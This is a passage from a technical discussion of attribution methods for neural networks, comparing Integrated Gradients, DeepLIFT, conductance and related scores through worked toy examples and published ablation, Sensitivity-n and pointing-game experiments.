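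On these image networks, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs near the input, also performed close to chance. The result therefore casts doubt on using any of these methods to predict the effect of single pixels, but it doesn't show a fault specific to complete methods. The tests on five tabular datasets are better evidence of such a fault, because the simpler local methods sometimes did much better than Integrated Gradients and SHAP.

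### Different neighbourhoods, different questions

In 2022, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju proposed treating attribution methods as approximations of a model by a simpler function over some neighbourhood. For Integrated Gradients, the neighbourhood is the set of points between the baseline x′ and the input x. The average gradient over these points is the single list of slopes closest, in squared error, to the network's gradients there, and multiplying it by x − x′ gives the Integrated Gradients scores. The plain gradient is the closest list when the neighbourhood is the input alone, and SmoothGrad is the closest list when it is a set of noisy copies around the input.

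In network B, the slope is 3 for the first half of the path and −1 for the second, so the gradient at the input is −1 and the average gradient along the path is +1. Both values are correct, and the user can infer from the difference that the slope changes somewhere between the baseline and the input. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, Han and his co-authors prove that for methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients there is always some neighbourhood where the attribution doesn't match the model. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues is stronger because it shows that the failure occurs in the region around the input that the user wants to know about.

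This account doesn't explain every difference between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. The networks f and g have identical outputs over every neighbourhood, yet DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives them different scores. When the two methods disagree because of how a network implements a function, the disagreement doesn't show that they measure different properties of that function.

### Questions that scores or extra queries can settle

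The theorem does not rule out some narrower inferences. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient shows whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in one feature. In a linear model, all the usual methods recover the response exactly. The theorem also doesn't cover resetting a feature to its baseline, because the baseline lies outside the range it considers. In A, B and C, resetting x₁ to 0 lowers the output by exactly 1, as the score implies. When inputs interact, as in the minimum of two numbers, a feature's score can differ from the effect of removing that feature alone, so experiments are needed to determine how well the two match in trained networks.

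These axioms and theorems don't guarantee that a score is informative about the data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that Integrated Gradients, SHAP and several other methods give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the label. Suppose that x₁ is a signal plus independent noise and x₂ is the noise alone. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal perfectly. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT both give x₂ a score of −x₂. This score correctly describes the model, which uses x₂ to cancel the noise, but if the signal indicated a disease, a doctor would be wrong to take x₂ for a symptom.

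For a larger change to a feature, the direct solution is to make the change and run the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs a user needs when the change could be anywhere in a range. Let δ be the width of the range, ε the smallest effect of interest and L a limit on how steeply the output can change. With n random changes to one feature, their formula for the chance of detecting an effect is

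1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

For a range δ of 5%, an effect ε of 1% and L = 1, five runs have a 92% chance of detecting the effect. For ten pixels that change together, the estimated number of runs rises to roughly 20,000, because the fraction 2ε/(Lδ) is raised to the tenth power.

These numbers are too low for some functions. The formula assumes that the largest effect lies well inside the range, but an output that rises steadily has its largest effect at the edge. The fraction can then be half as large for each pixel, and reaching 90% takes 11 runs for one pixel and about 22 million for ten. Testing the edge directly would find this effect in a single run, so a user who has some idea of how the network behaves can do much better than random sampling.

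*Sum-of-Parts (2023)* argues for scoring groups of features instead. It presents an impossibility result, in which a single group of correlated features is enough to make standard attributions fail even for very simple functions, and a positive result for grouped attributions. It criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for offering no clear way forward, but they do propose querying the model. Groups help when several inputs matter only together, but they don't show how the output responds to small changes. Adding up the scores in a group still compares only the input with the baseline, and Bilodeau and colleagues extend their theorem to changes in several features at once.

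Feature maps are convenient groups for direct queries because there are far fewer of them than pixels. Testing one specified change to each of the 256 maps in GoogLeNet's block 3a takes 256 forward passes per image, compared with 50,176 for the same test on every pixel.

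## Removing hidden units to test the scores

Ablation can also test an attribution method. A researcher removes a hidden unit or a whole feature map, runs the network again and compares the change in the logit with the attribution score of that unit or map. Some researchers set the removed unit to zero and others reset it to its baseline value, and this choice affects the results. Unlike removing pixels, ablation leaves the photograph intact, although the later layers may still receive activations that no photograph would produce.

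### Ablation on a small network

The network g outputs ReLU(a − b). At the input (3, 1), the hidden units are a = 2 and b = 1, and at the baseline both are 0. Resetting a to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, while resetting b to 0 raises it from 1 to 2. If we count a fall as positive, the effect is 1 for a and −1 for b.

| | a | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the unit alone | 1 | −1 | 0 |
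| Total conductance; DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Layer Integrated Gradients; DeepLIFT, Rescale | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Neither pair of scores predicts the effects of both removals, and no complete method could. Complete scores must add up to 1, but the two effects add up to 0, so the errors for a and b must total at least 1. Both pairs in the table reach this minimum. Conductance has an error of 0.5 on each unit, and layer Integrated Gradients has an error of 1 on a and none on b.

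The effects don't add up to 1 because the units interact. Unit a adds 2 to the output when b is at zero, but only 1 when b is at its actual value. Removing a from the full network measures only the smaller amount. If we reset both units together, the output falls by 1, as every complete method predicts. A mismatch between a unit's score and the effect of removing that unit alone can therefore come from interaction between units or from a poor score.

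Correlations don't show this kind of error. With two units, any scores that rank a above b have a Pearson correlation of 1 with the effects, however wrong the amounts are.

### Single feature maps in GoogLeNet

Dhamdhere and colleagues ran the test on GoogLeNet with 100 ImageNet photographs. They removed a filter by setting its bias to minus infinity, which makes the ReLU output zero everywhere in the feature map. The resulting fall in the top class's logit is the filter's ablation score. For each photograph, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance, out of 5,484 in nine blocks, and removed them one at a time. They calculated the correlation between conductance and ablation score, and repeated the process for three other measures.

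They also tested a convolutional network that classifies the sentiment of sentences. It applies 256 filters to windows of three to six words, keeps each filter's largest value and passes these values through a layer of ten units to the output. The table gives the correlations for both networks.

| Measure | GoogLeNet | Sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Total conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
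| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Activation is nearly useless for predicting ablation scores because it doesn't indicate whether a filter raises or lowers the logit. In the sentiment network, a single sentence usually had many positive and many negative ablation scores.

Internal influence does worse on the sentiment network than on GoogLeNet, and even has the wrong sign on average. This can happen because it leaves out the factor dy/dα. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute the wrong sign to the mostly negative numbers that represent the words. That can only be part of the explanation, because dy/dα also depends on the filter's weights.

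If each measure was tested on its own top ten filters, the GoogLeNet correlations come from different sets of filters and can't show whether a measure left an important filter out of its top ten.

In a further experiment on GoogLeNet, Dhamdhere and colleagues removed several filters at once. The predicted class changed after an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters were removed. Only three of the 100 photographs needed more than ten removals, and the maximum was 16. When the researchers instead removed the ten filters with the highest internal influence, the prediction changed for only five photographs. This difference arises because internal influence can be high for a filter that is barely active, and removing such a filter changes little. The experiment compared conductance only with internal influence, so it doesn't show that conductance finds important filters better than gradient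 times activation does.

### Why single removals match the gradient

Gradient times activation predicted the ablation scores best in both networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider this an artefact, because removing filters one at a time is much like computing a discrete gradient.

The argument can be made exact for a network of convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling. Suppose that, as a feature map's activations shrink to zero, no later ReLU switches on or off and no pooling window selects a different unit. The logit is then a linear function of these activations. Removing the map lowers the logit by

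Σᵤ yᵤ · ∂F/∂yᵤ,

where the sum runs over the map's units. This is the map's gradient times activation. In a large network, removing one map among hundreds may switch few of the later ReLUs, so the estimate is often good. Conductance also averages over dimmed versions of the photograph, in which many of those ReLUs are in a different state.

Removing hidden units one at a time can miss their joint effect, as it does in the saturated network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂) if we treat i₁ and i₂ as hidden units. Gradient times activation gives each unit a score of 0, which correctly predicts that removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged. Layer Integrated Gradients gives each a score of ½, which is wrong for the single removals, but only its scores sum to the fall of 1 when both units are removed.

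Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters by setting them to zero, which adds to the advantage of gradient times activation because that score also compares a filter with zero. Conductance instead compares a filter's activations with those on a black image, which biases can make positive. Suppose a unit has an activation of 0.8 on the black image and 1 on the photograph, and the logit rises with it at a constant slope of 1. Its conductance is 0.2, but setting it to zero lowers the logit by 1.

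The authors are therefore right that the comparison is unfair to conductance as a measure of each filter's share of the output, but it is fair if the user wants to know what would happen if a particular filter were switched off. Gradient times activation predicted this effect better, and it needs only one backward pass.

### Filters for a new classifier

Dhamdhere and colleagues also tested the scores without removing filters. They reasoned that filters with high scores across many images of a class should help to recognise that class. They chose four sets of five ImageNet labels, one of dog breeds, one of water vessels and two random. For each label, they used about 30 images to select filters and about 20 to test them. For each measure, they selected the k filters with the highest combined scores for any label, then tested how well a simple linear classifier could identify the label from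 those filters alone. The table shows the accuracy over all four sets, where guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Measure | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total conductance | 68.9% | 81.6% | 86.0% | 87.8% |
| Gradient times activation | 56.9% | 76.0% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Internal influence | 48.5% | 62.2% | 71.4% | 72.5% |
| Activation | 46.5% | 48.5% | 55.8% | 60.5% |

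Conductance now comes first, and its lead is largest when the classifier has five filters. On one of the random sets, which included meerkats and cheeseburgers, five filters chosen by conductance gave an accuracy of 88.1%, compared with 67.9% for gradient times activation. Internal influence beat conductance once in the detailed results, by 71.95% to 70.73% with 15 filters on water vessels. These percentages fit a test set of 82 images, so the difference is one image.

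The reversal supports the claim that single removals favour gradient times activation, but the two tests also measure different things. The new classifier tests what information the filters carry about the labels, and GoogLeNet may not use that information. A filter could detect meerkats very well and still have little effect on GoogLeNet's meerkat logit. The classifier result is a good reason to use conductance to choose a few informative filters for a new task, but it is weaker evidence of how accurately conductance divides a logit.

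Dhamdhere and colleagues also used conductance to study the sentiment network. Across about 4,000 sentences, almost every filter contributed to either positive or negative sentiment, but not both. They identified filters with high conductance for the phrase "not bad" and found that the other sentences with high conductance for those filters mostly contained negations. They conclude that the network has filters dedicated to negation. The example sentences make this plausible, but a stronger test would be to remove those filters and check whether the network then misreads negated sentences.

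### Conductance against DeepLIFT on handwritten digits

In a 2018 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues compared total conductance with DeepLIFT on the hidden units of a small convolutional network for MNIST handwritten digits. They changed the ablation test in several ways. They reset units to their activations on a black image instead of to zero, and they removed 10% of a layer's units at once, choosing those whose activations differed most from this baseline. They also measured the absolute difference between the sum of the removed units' scores and the actual change in the output, so a method had to predict the size of the change. The output was the top class's logit minus the average logit of all classes.

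| Method | Mean error, first convolutional layer | Mean error, second convolutional layer | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 s |
| Total conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,083 s |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale in all layers | 454.4 | 255.1 | 13.7 s |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15.3 s |
| Gradient times change in activation | 457.3 | 255.3 | 13.8 s |

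The choice of DeepLIFT rule mattered far more than the choice between DeepLIFT and Conductance. In the second layer, the default rules, which use RevealCancel in the fully connected layers, reduced DeepLIFT's error by 43% compared with Rescale everywhere. Switching from Conductance to DeepLIFT with Rescale changed the error by less than 0.2%. In the first layer, the corresponding differences were 7% and less than 1%.

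The other methods may have nearly tied for a reason that doesn't depend on what the network learned. In a ReLU network without biases and with an all-zero baseline, conductance, Rescale and gradient times activation must give identical scores, while RevealCancel can still differ. The results follow this pattern closely. The number of steps also made almost no difference, as we would expect if the gradient hardly changed along the path. The network may have had small biases, but this is a guess, since Shrikumar and colleagues don't report their size. Because of this possibility, similar errors on this network are only weak evidence that the methods would agree on others.

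The same reasoning may explain why RevealCancel did better. On g without its bias, RevealCancel gives a and b scores of 2.5 and −0.5, while the other three methods give 3 and −1. Removing a lowers the output by 2, so RevealCancel's score for a is closer. Removing b raises the output by 1, so the other methods' score for b is exactly right and RevealCancel's is off by 0.5. The MNIST test removed only the units that had changed most, which resembles removing a and leaving b. A different choice of units might have reduced or reversed RevealCancel's advantage.

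In most cases, Shrikumar and colleagues advise against gradient times change in activation because of saturation. The method had about the same error as conductance in one part of the table, but they say this shouldn't be expected elsewhere.

Conductance can run faster than it did in this test. With ten steps it took about 40 times as long as DeepLIFT, but using 100 steps only doubled its time. If the time grows linearly with the number of steps, each step took about 6 seconds, on top of a fixed 500 seconds or so. Shrikumar and colleagues note that their program processed the images one at a time and that better batching would make it faster.

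### Ablation in ResNet-50

Newer studies apply similar scores to larger convolutional networks. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) calculated how much each feature map in ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with skip connections, contributed to the top logit for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Their formula for hidden units is the same as total conductance, but they credit it to a 2019 paper by Tanaka and colleagues on models of the retina.

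They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these contributions, a small network that learns to rebuild its data from a few active components, which they call modes. Each mode is a group of feature maps that tend to contribute together. For comparison, they trained another autoencoder on the maps' activations. Both rebuilt their data about equally well, with R² values of 0.85 and 0.84.

To test the modes, they found the one that best matched each class and removed its most heavily weighted feature maps. Removing 2% of the maps, chosen from the two modes that best matched the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and had little effect on others. When they kept only the selected maps, the network could recognise little except the chosen class. Across classes, eliminating a class took fewer removals with modes based on contributions than with modes based on activations.

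This extends the GoogLeNet finding that activation is a poor guide to a filter's effect. But the removal experiments compare contributions only with activations, so they don't show whether conductance works better than gradient times activation. That comparison would be useful because the path-based scores are slower. With ten steps, they took 293 milliseconds per image, about three times the 93 milliseconds for a one-step variant of gradient times activation. In the MNIST comparison, the ratio was 40.

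Melander and colleagues also found that positive and negative scores within a feature map are more likely to cancel in the early layers. There, maps with large positive scores at some positions also tended to have large negative scores at others. This link was weaker in later layers.

In their experiments on a vision transformer, removing all the attention units in one block, or all the units in the block's other main component, reduced performance by only about 10%, because the skip connection still carried information from the previous block.

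### Scores for the effect of one unit on another

Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, used ablation to choose among attribution methods on ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet. They explained the activation of a feature map in a later layer rather than the logit. For each target map, they collected the 50 image patches that activated it most. They then removed maps from an earlier layer, collected the top 50 patches again and counted how many of the original ones remained. If few remained, the removed maps strongly influenced what the target detects.

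They scored the earlier maps with layer Integrated Gradients, using a zero baseline and 50 steps, and ignored the signs of the scores. When they removed a single map, the correlation between its score and the change in the target's patches was above 0.6 in every layer they tested, and almost perfect in several layers of ResNet-50. The correlation fell as they removed larger groups of up to 50 maps. We would expect this if the maps interact, because adding up individual scores doesn't account for how one map's effect depends on the others.

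Cao and colleagues compared these scores with several alternatives, including the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, layer-wise relevance propagation and GradientSHAP. Layer Integrated Gradients had the highest correlation in most cases, with GradientSHAP close behind. This supports using a path, but it doesn't contradict the success of gradient times activation in the earlier GoogLeNet test, because a change in the patches that most activate a map is a different quantity from a change in the logit.

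They also measured the network's accuracy after removing the highest-scoring maps. In block 5a of GoogLeNet, this reduced accuracy almost to zero, while removing the same number of random maps had very little effect. Most maps matter little for any one class, so it is easy to do better than random selection, and the comparison with other attribution methods is more informative.

Neither study repeats the comparison with DeepLIFT on a modern convolutional network, because Melander and colleagues don't test DeepLIFT and Cao and colleagues leave out both DeepLIFT and Conductance. We can't assume that the MNIST result holds for ResNet-50, because ResNet-50's biases are probably large enough to separate methods that nearly tied on MNIST. In the ResNet-50 variant that Hesse and colleagues trained, the biases were large enough to separate Integrated Gradients from gradient times input.

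DeepLIFT's default rules would also lose their advantage in ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet. They use RevealCancel only in fully connected layers, and the only such layer in these networks is the linear one that produces the logits. That layer has no nonlinearity for RevealCancel to act on, so the default rules amount to using Rescale throughout. A useful repeat of the experiment would have to apply RevealCancel to the convolutional layers, where Shrikumar and colleagues suspected it could pick up noise.

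### Conductance for choosing a model

*Model-Specific Task Similarity for Vision-Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance* (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses conductance to help choose between vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. Many of these models are freely available, and a user with a new task and a few unlabelled images has to guess which one will work best. The method predicts a model's rank on the new task from its known ranks on other tasks. It gives more weight to tasks that use the model's layers in a similar way, as measured by conductance.

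To describe this use, Yang and colleagues calculate the conductance of each block in the part of the model that processes images. There is no class label, so they explain the length of the vector that represents the image. They average the absolute scores within each block. Signed totals would give a flat profile because, by completeness, every block that carries all the information to the output has the same total. With absolute scores, the profile depends partly on how much the positive and negative scores in each block would cancel if summed.

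They tested the method on 48 models and 21 datasets, with one image from the new task and 25 from each of the others. They used NDCG@5, a score that is 1 for a perfect ranking of the top five, to measure how well the method ranked the best models. The method scored 0.707, compared with 0.616 for SWAB, an earlier method based on text descriptions of the tasks.

Much of this gain came from the way Yang and colleagues compare the profiles. When they kept the conductances but replaced their own measure with cosine similarity, the score fell to 0.639, only slightly above SWAB. They didn't test other attribution methods in place of conductance, though they say another might improve the results. The experiment shows that conductance profiles are useful for choosing a model, but not that they are more useful than scores that take less computation. This matters because a user has to calculate a profile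 for every candidate model, which Yang and colleagues call the main practical bottleneck.

### Integrated Gradients inside language models

Researchers who study language models have also adapted Integrated Gradients in several ways to score hidden units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes conductance as arguably the most principled version, but notes that recent benchmarks don't use it. Two similar formulas have replaced it. One of them, IG-activations, is essentially layer Integrated Gradients.

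IG-inputs follows the same path of inputs as conductance, but averages a unit's gradient over the path, then multiplies the average by the unit's total change. The two methods agree if the unit changes at a constant rate. On g, both units have a nonzero gradient for half of the path, so IG-inputs scores a at 2 × ½ = 1 and b at 1 × (−½) = −0.5. These scores add up to 0.5, although the output rose by 1.

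In their main experiments, Arora and colleagues compared IG-activations with RelP, which replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear one that gives the same output for the current input. They tested both methods on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, using a task in which it had to choose between singular and plural verbs. They kept only the highest-scoring units, set the rest to their average activations and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. RelP did better in almost all settings, and about 200 units were enough to preserve nearly all of the preference. RelP needed one backward pass, while IG-activations used ten.

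## Testing pixel scores by removal and by known answers

Researchers can test pixel scores as they test scores for hidden units, by removing some pixels, running the network again and comparing the change in the output with the pixels' scores. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT both score pixels, so researchers can compare the two methods directly this way, but the network has to classify a damaged image. Other researchers build data in which they already know which inputs matter, and check whether the scores pick them out.

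### Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues define a property called Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every set S of n inputs,

Σ aᵢ (over all i in S) = F(x) − F(x with the inputs in S set to zero).

If n is the total number of inputs, the only possible set is the whole image, and the condition is completeness with a zero baseline. If n is 1, each pixel's score must equal the effect of removing that pixel alone. The Occlusion-1 method satisfies this by definition, because it scores each pixel by the change in the output when only that pixel is removed.

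Checking every set is impossible, since a 28 × 28 pixel digit has 306,936 pairs of pixels alone. Ancona and colleagues therefore drew 100 random sets for each image and each set size n, from one pixel up to about 80% of the image. For each set, they added up the scores and measured the change in the output. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the two over the 100 sets, averaged the correlations over about 1,000 samples from each dataset, and plotted the average against n.

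| Data | Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Fully connected, two hidden layers, in four versions | 97.9–98.1% |
| MNIST digits | Convolutional, in four versions | 98.6–99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Convolutional, ReLUs only | 80.5% |
| ImageNet-type photographs | Inception V3 | 95.9% |
| IMDB film reviews | Fully connected, one hidden layer | 87.3% |
| IMDB film reviews | LSTM, a recurrent network with gates | 87.3% |

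The four versions of the MNIST networks used ReLU, tanh, sigmoid or softplus, a smooth relative of the ReLU.

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule behaved almost alike on every network except the LSTM. The LSTM's gates multiply activations, so DeepLIFT is no longer complete there. Ancona and colleagues therefore claim that DeepLIFT usually approximates Integrated Gradients well.

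Some of this agreement was unavoidable. The fully connected network for film reviews has one layer of nonlinearities below its logit, so the two methods must give that logit the same scores whatever the network has learned. The ReLU networks may also have behaved almost as if they had no biases, in which case the methods would nearly coincide. The tanh, sigmoid and softplus versions are more informative because neither proof covers them.

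Similar behaviour also doesn't mean both methods are right. On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether removing pixels would raise or lower the output.

Occlusion-1 did best for single pixels, by definition, but its correlation fell steadily as n grew. Ancona and colleagues show why with a handwritten zero and a convolutional network that uses sigmoids. Integrated Gradients, unlike Occlusion-1, gave high scores to the empty space inside the digit. They then removed pixels one by one, starting with the highest scores. The pixels chosen by Occlusion-1 had the larger effect at first, but those chosen by Integrated Gradients overtook them after about 20 removals. Ancona and colleagues explain that the pixels in the middle matter little individually but have a large effect together.

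The choice of baseline contributes to this result. The images were scaled so that the background is −1 and the strokes are 1, which makes the baseline of zero a medium grey. Removing a background pixel therefore paints a grey dot on the image. Integrated Gradients would have given the empty space a score of zero if the baseline had been equal to the background.

### Why no method passes for every n

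Proposition 4 in the same paper states that the methods all satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. In that case they also give identical scores.

Sensitivity-1 requires each pixel's score to equal the effect of removing that pixel alone. If that holds, Sensitivity-2 requires the effect of removing two pixels together to equal the sum of their separate effects. In the saturated network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂), the output changes only when both inputs are removed, so no pair of scores can satisfy both conditions. More generally, ten inputs have ten scores but can be removed in 1,023 combinations. The scores can match the effect of every combination only if each effect is the sum of the effects of removing its inputs one at a time.

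A model can be nonlinear even if the effects of its inputs add up, and the proof is slightly wrong to assume otherwise. The network 3x₁ − 4·ReLU(x₁ − 0.5) + x₂ from an earlier example is nonlinear in x₁, but its two inputs don't interact. At (1, 1), removing either input lowers the output by 1 and removing both lowers it by 2. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT score each input at 1, so they pass for both values of n. Gradient times input fails because it scores x₁ at −1. The exact condition for Integrated Gradients to pass is that the model is a sum of functions of single inputs. The correction makes little practical difference for image classifiers, since recognising a shape requires combining pixels.

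A method can therefore fail Sensitivity-n because the pixels interact, even if no other way of giving each pixel one score would do better. This is why Ancona and colleagues compare correlations instead of counting passes and failures.

### The same curve from different maps

Two methods with the same Sensitivity-n curve can still have different maps. Suppose that an image has four pixels whose effects simply add up.

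| Pixel | Effect of removal | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

Each map has a correlation of 0.71 with the effects, but the correlation between the maps is 0. Over all possible sets of n pixels, two maps' summed scores have the same correlation as the maps themselves, because summing over sets multiplies the covariance and both variances by the same factor. The same holds for the correlation between a map and the effects here, because a set's effect is the sum of its pixels' effects. Both maps therefore keep a correlation of 0.71 for sets of one, two or three pixels, and testing larger sets gives them identical curves.

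This also limits how different the maps can be. If two maps of one image both correlate at r with the effects at some n, the correlation between the maps is at least 2r² − 1. This minimum is 0.81 for r = 0.95, so the maps must be similar, but it drops to 0.62 for r = 0.9 and slightly below zero for r = 0.7. Similar curves are therefore strong evidence of similar maps only when the curves are close to 1.

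Averaging over 1,000 images weakens the evidence further, because one method could do better on half of the images and the other on the rest. Correlating the two maps image by image would test directly whether they agree. Sensitivity-n is useful for checking whether the scores predict the effect of removing pixels.

Random sets also test only one type of removal. A random half of the pixels includes about half of every stroke or object, so the test rarely removes a whole object and leaves the rest of the picture intact. The type of removal matters for occlusion too. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares, the map focused on the main subject only if the squares were large.

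### Turning one digit into another

Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) used the scores to choose which pixels to erase to turn one digit into another, for example an 8 into a 3 or a 6. They trained a network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer on MNIST, where it reached 99.2% accuracy.

For each pixel, they subtracted its score for the target digit from its score for the original one. If the original is an 8 and the target is a 3, a large positive difference means the pixel supports the 8 much more than the 3. They then erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels (20% of the image), and measured how far the log-odds shifted towards the target digit. They repeated this for 1,000 images of the original digit.

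DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule produced larger shifts than the other backpropagation methods, and replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in various layers made the results worse. Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient times input, and using 10 intervals for the integral instead of 5 made little difference. Shrikumar and colleagues infer that saturation is uncommon on MNIST.

The digit test results follow the same pattern as those of the later test on hidden units, and small biases in the networks could explain both. The digit test is therefore better evidence that RevealCancel differs from the other methods than that the others generally agree.

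Erasing pixels is also a more natural change here than in most removal tests. Unlike photographs, these images have a neutral background, which is black and has the value zero, so an erased pixel looks like background. An 8 without its left-hand strokes looks like a 3, and the training data included many 3s.

### What removal does to a photograph

A black patch on a photograph can lower a class score by hiding the object or by adding an edge that the network has never seen. Changing the colour doesn't fully solve this, because a network can still respond to the patch's shape and position (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*).

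The order of removal affects how serious the problem is. In *Optimising for Interpretability*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021) remove the least important pixels first, because starting with the most important ones puts artefacts in the regions that matter most. If the ranking is good, the class score should stay level or rise at first. This order avoids the worst artefacts early on, but it mainly tests whether a method recognises irrelevant pixels.

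Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026), in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*, combine both orders in one measure. They remove the k% of inputs with the lowest scores and record the network's performance, P₁. They then start again from the full input, remove the other inputs and record the performance P₂. With P as the original performance, the coefficient is

EPC = (k/100) · (P₁ − P₂)/P.

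Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 90%. Its accuracy falls to 81% when the 80% of pixels with the lowest scores are removed, and to 27% when it receives only those pixels. The coefficient is then 0.8 × (81 − 27)/90 = 0.48, out of an expected maximum of 0.8. A final score summarises the coefficient over all values of k.

Oliva and Lago-Fernández found Integrated Gradients the strongest method overall across tables, text and images. On photographs, they compared replacing pixels with zeros and blurring them, and they recommend blurring because it reduces the artefacts that bias removal tests on complex images. But blurring keeps a region's average colour, so it tests the importance of detail more than the importance of the region as a whole.

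They didn't test DeepLIFT, but part of their result also applies to it. Their MNIST network has a single hidden layer of 20 units, so DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and Integrated Gradients would give each pixel the same score for a given logit. No removal test of those scores could distinguish the two methods on that network. Their results on photographs don't carry over to DeepLIFT because those networks are deeper.

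### Two motifs in simulated DNA

Researchers can test scores without removing anything if they use data with a planted answer. Shrikumar and colleagues did this with the simulated DNA mentioned earlier. They took sequences of 200 random letters and inserted up to three copies of two short patterns, or motifs, that the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind to. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither.

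One convolutional network was trained to detect GATA1, TAL1 and the presence of both, with an output for each. It had two convolutional layers, an average over all positions and a fully connected layer. The baseline contained the average frequency of each letter at every position.

According to the planted answer, a TAL1 motif should score highly for the output that detects TAL1 and close to zero for the one that detects GATA1. Both motifs should score highly for the output that requires both. Better matches to a motif should also score higher than weaker ones.

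Gradient times input failed the last requirement. Its scores jumped once a match reached a certain strength and hardly differed among stronger matches. The scores of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT rose more gradually.

On the output that required both motifs, however, Integrated Gradients, Rescale and gradient times input sometimes gave a clear TAL1 motif a score of zero or less. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this for all strong TAL1 matches, but using it in the convolutional layers too made the scores noisier.

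Integrated Gradients and Rescale both fail here, which is more informative than their similarity on MNIST. The jump in the scores of gradient times input shows that thresholds matter in this network, so it isn't close to the bias-free case where all three methods must agree.

Shrikumar and colleagues report how often each method missed TAL1, but these proportions don't show whether Integrated Gradients and Rescale missed it in the same sequences. There is reason to expect that they did. If the network combines the two motifs roughly like a minimum, both methods give all the credit to the weaker signal, so both would miss TAL1 in sequences where its signal is stronger than GATA1's. Comparing the methods sequence by sequence would test this.

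Whether a miss counts as an error depends on the question being asked, as in the earlier dispute about the minimum of two numbers. For a biologist looking for motifs that work together, the planted answer is the right one, so two methods can agree and still be wrong if they both miss it.

### Several photographs in one grid

Researchers can also build tests with known answers from ordinary photographs. In the Grid Pointing Game, they arrange photographs of different classes in a grid and use an attribution method to find which pixels support one of the classes. The score is the share of all positive attribution that falls in the photograph of that class. In a 2 × 2 grid, evenly spread attributions score 0.25.

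Rao and colleagues ran this test mainly on VGG19 and ResNet-152, and got similar results on five other networks. They used only photographs that the network classified with at least 0.99 confidence. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did poorly when scoring pixels. Positive scores were almost as common outside the correct photograph as inside it.

The methods may still have assigned the net credit to the correct photographs, because the test ignores negative attributions. Suppose the correct photograph has positive scores adding up to 60 and negative scores adding up to −50, while each of the other three has 50 and −50. All the net credit is in the correct photograph, but the test score is only 60/210 = 0.29.

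The Integrated Gradients results improved greatly when Rao and colleagues blurred the maps so that nearby positive and negative scores cancelled, which supports this explanation. The largest blur had a standard deviation of about 64 pixels, and each photograph in the grid is 224 pixels wide, so the smoothed scores can identify the right photograph but not the right pixels within it.

Smoothing also revealed a difference between Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, which had looked similar. It helped both methods on VGG19 but only Integrated Gradients on a ResNet. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalisation, which the ResNet has and the standard VGG19 doesn't. When they added it to VGG19, smoothing no longer helped gradient times input. This result fits the theory, because batch normalisation introduces biases, which can make the two methods differ.

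Methods can also differ because researchers apply them at different layers. Grad-CAM, for example, usually scores positions in the last convolutional layer. It weights each feature map by its average gradient, adds up the weighted maps and discards negative values. It did much better on the grids than Integrated Gradients did at the pixels, but it explained only the layers after that one. When Rao and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients and gradient times input to the last convolutional layer, both did about as well as Grad-CAM.

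On ResNet-152, this agreement follows from the architecture, because everything above the last convolutional layer is linear, as in GoogLeNet. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and DeepLIFT must therefore give identical scores at that layer. The gradient is also the same at every position of a map, so summing these scores over the maps at each position gives the Grad-CAM score before Grad-CAM discards negative values. VGG19 has fully connected layers with ReLUs above its last convolutional layer, so its results are better evidence that the methods perform alike.

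The grid test assumes that the network finds evidence for a class only in the photograph of that class. But if a grid contains two breeds of dog, for example, features of one dog can raise the logit for the other breed, and an accurate attribution should then include those features.

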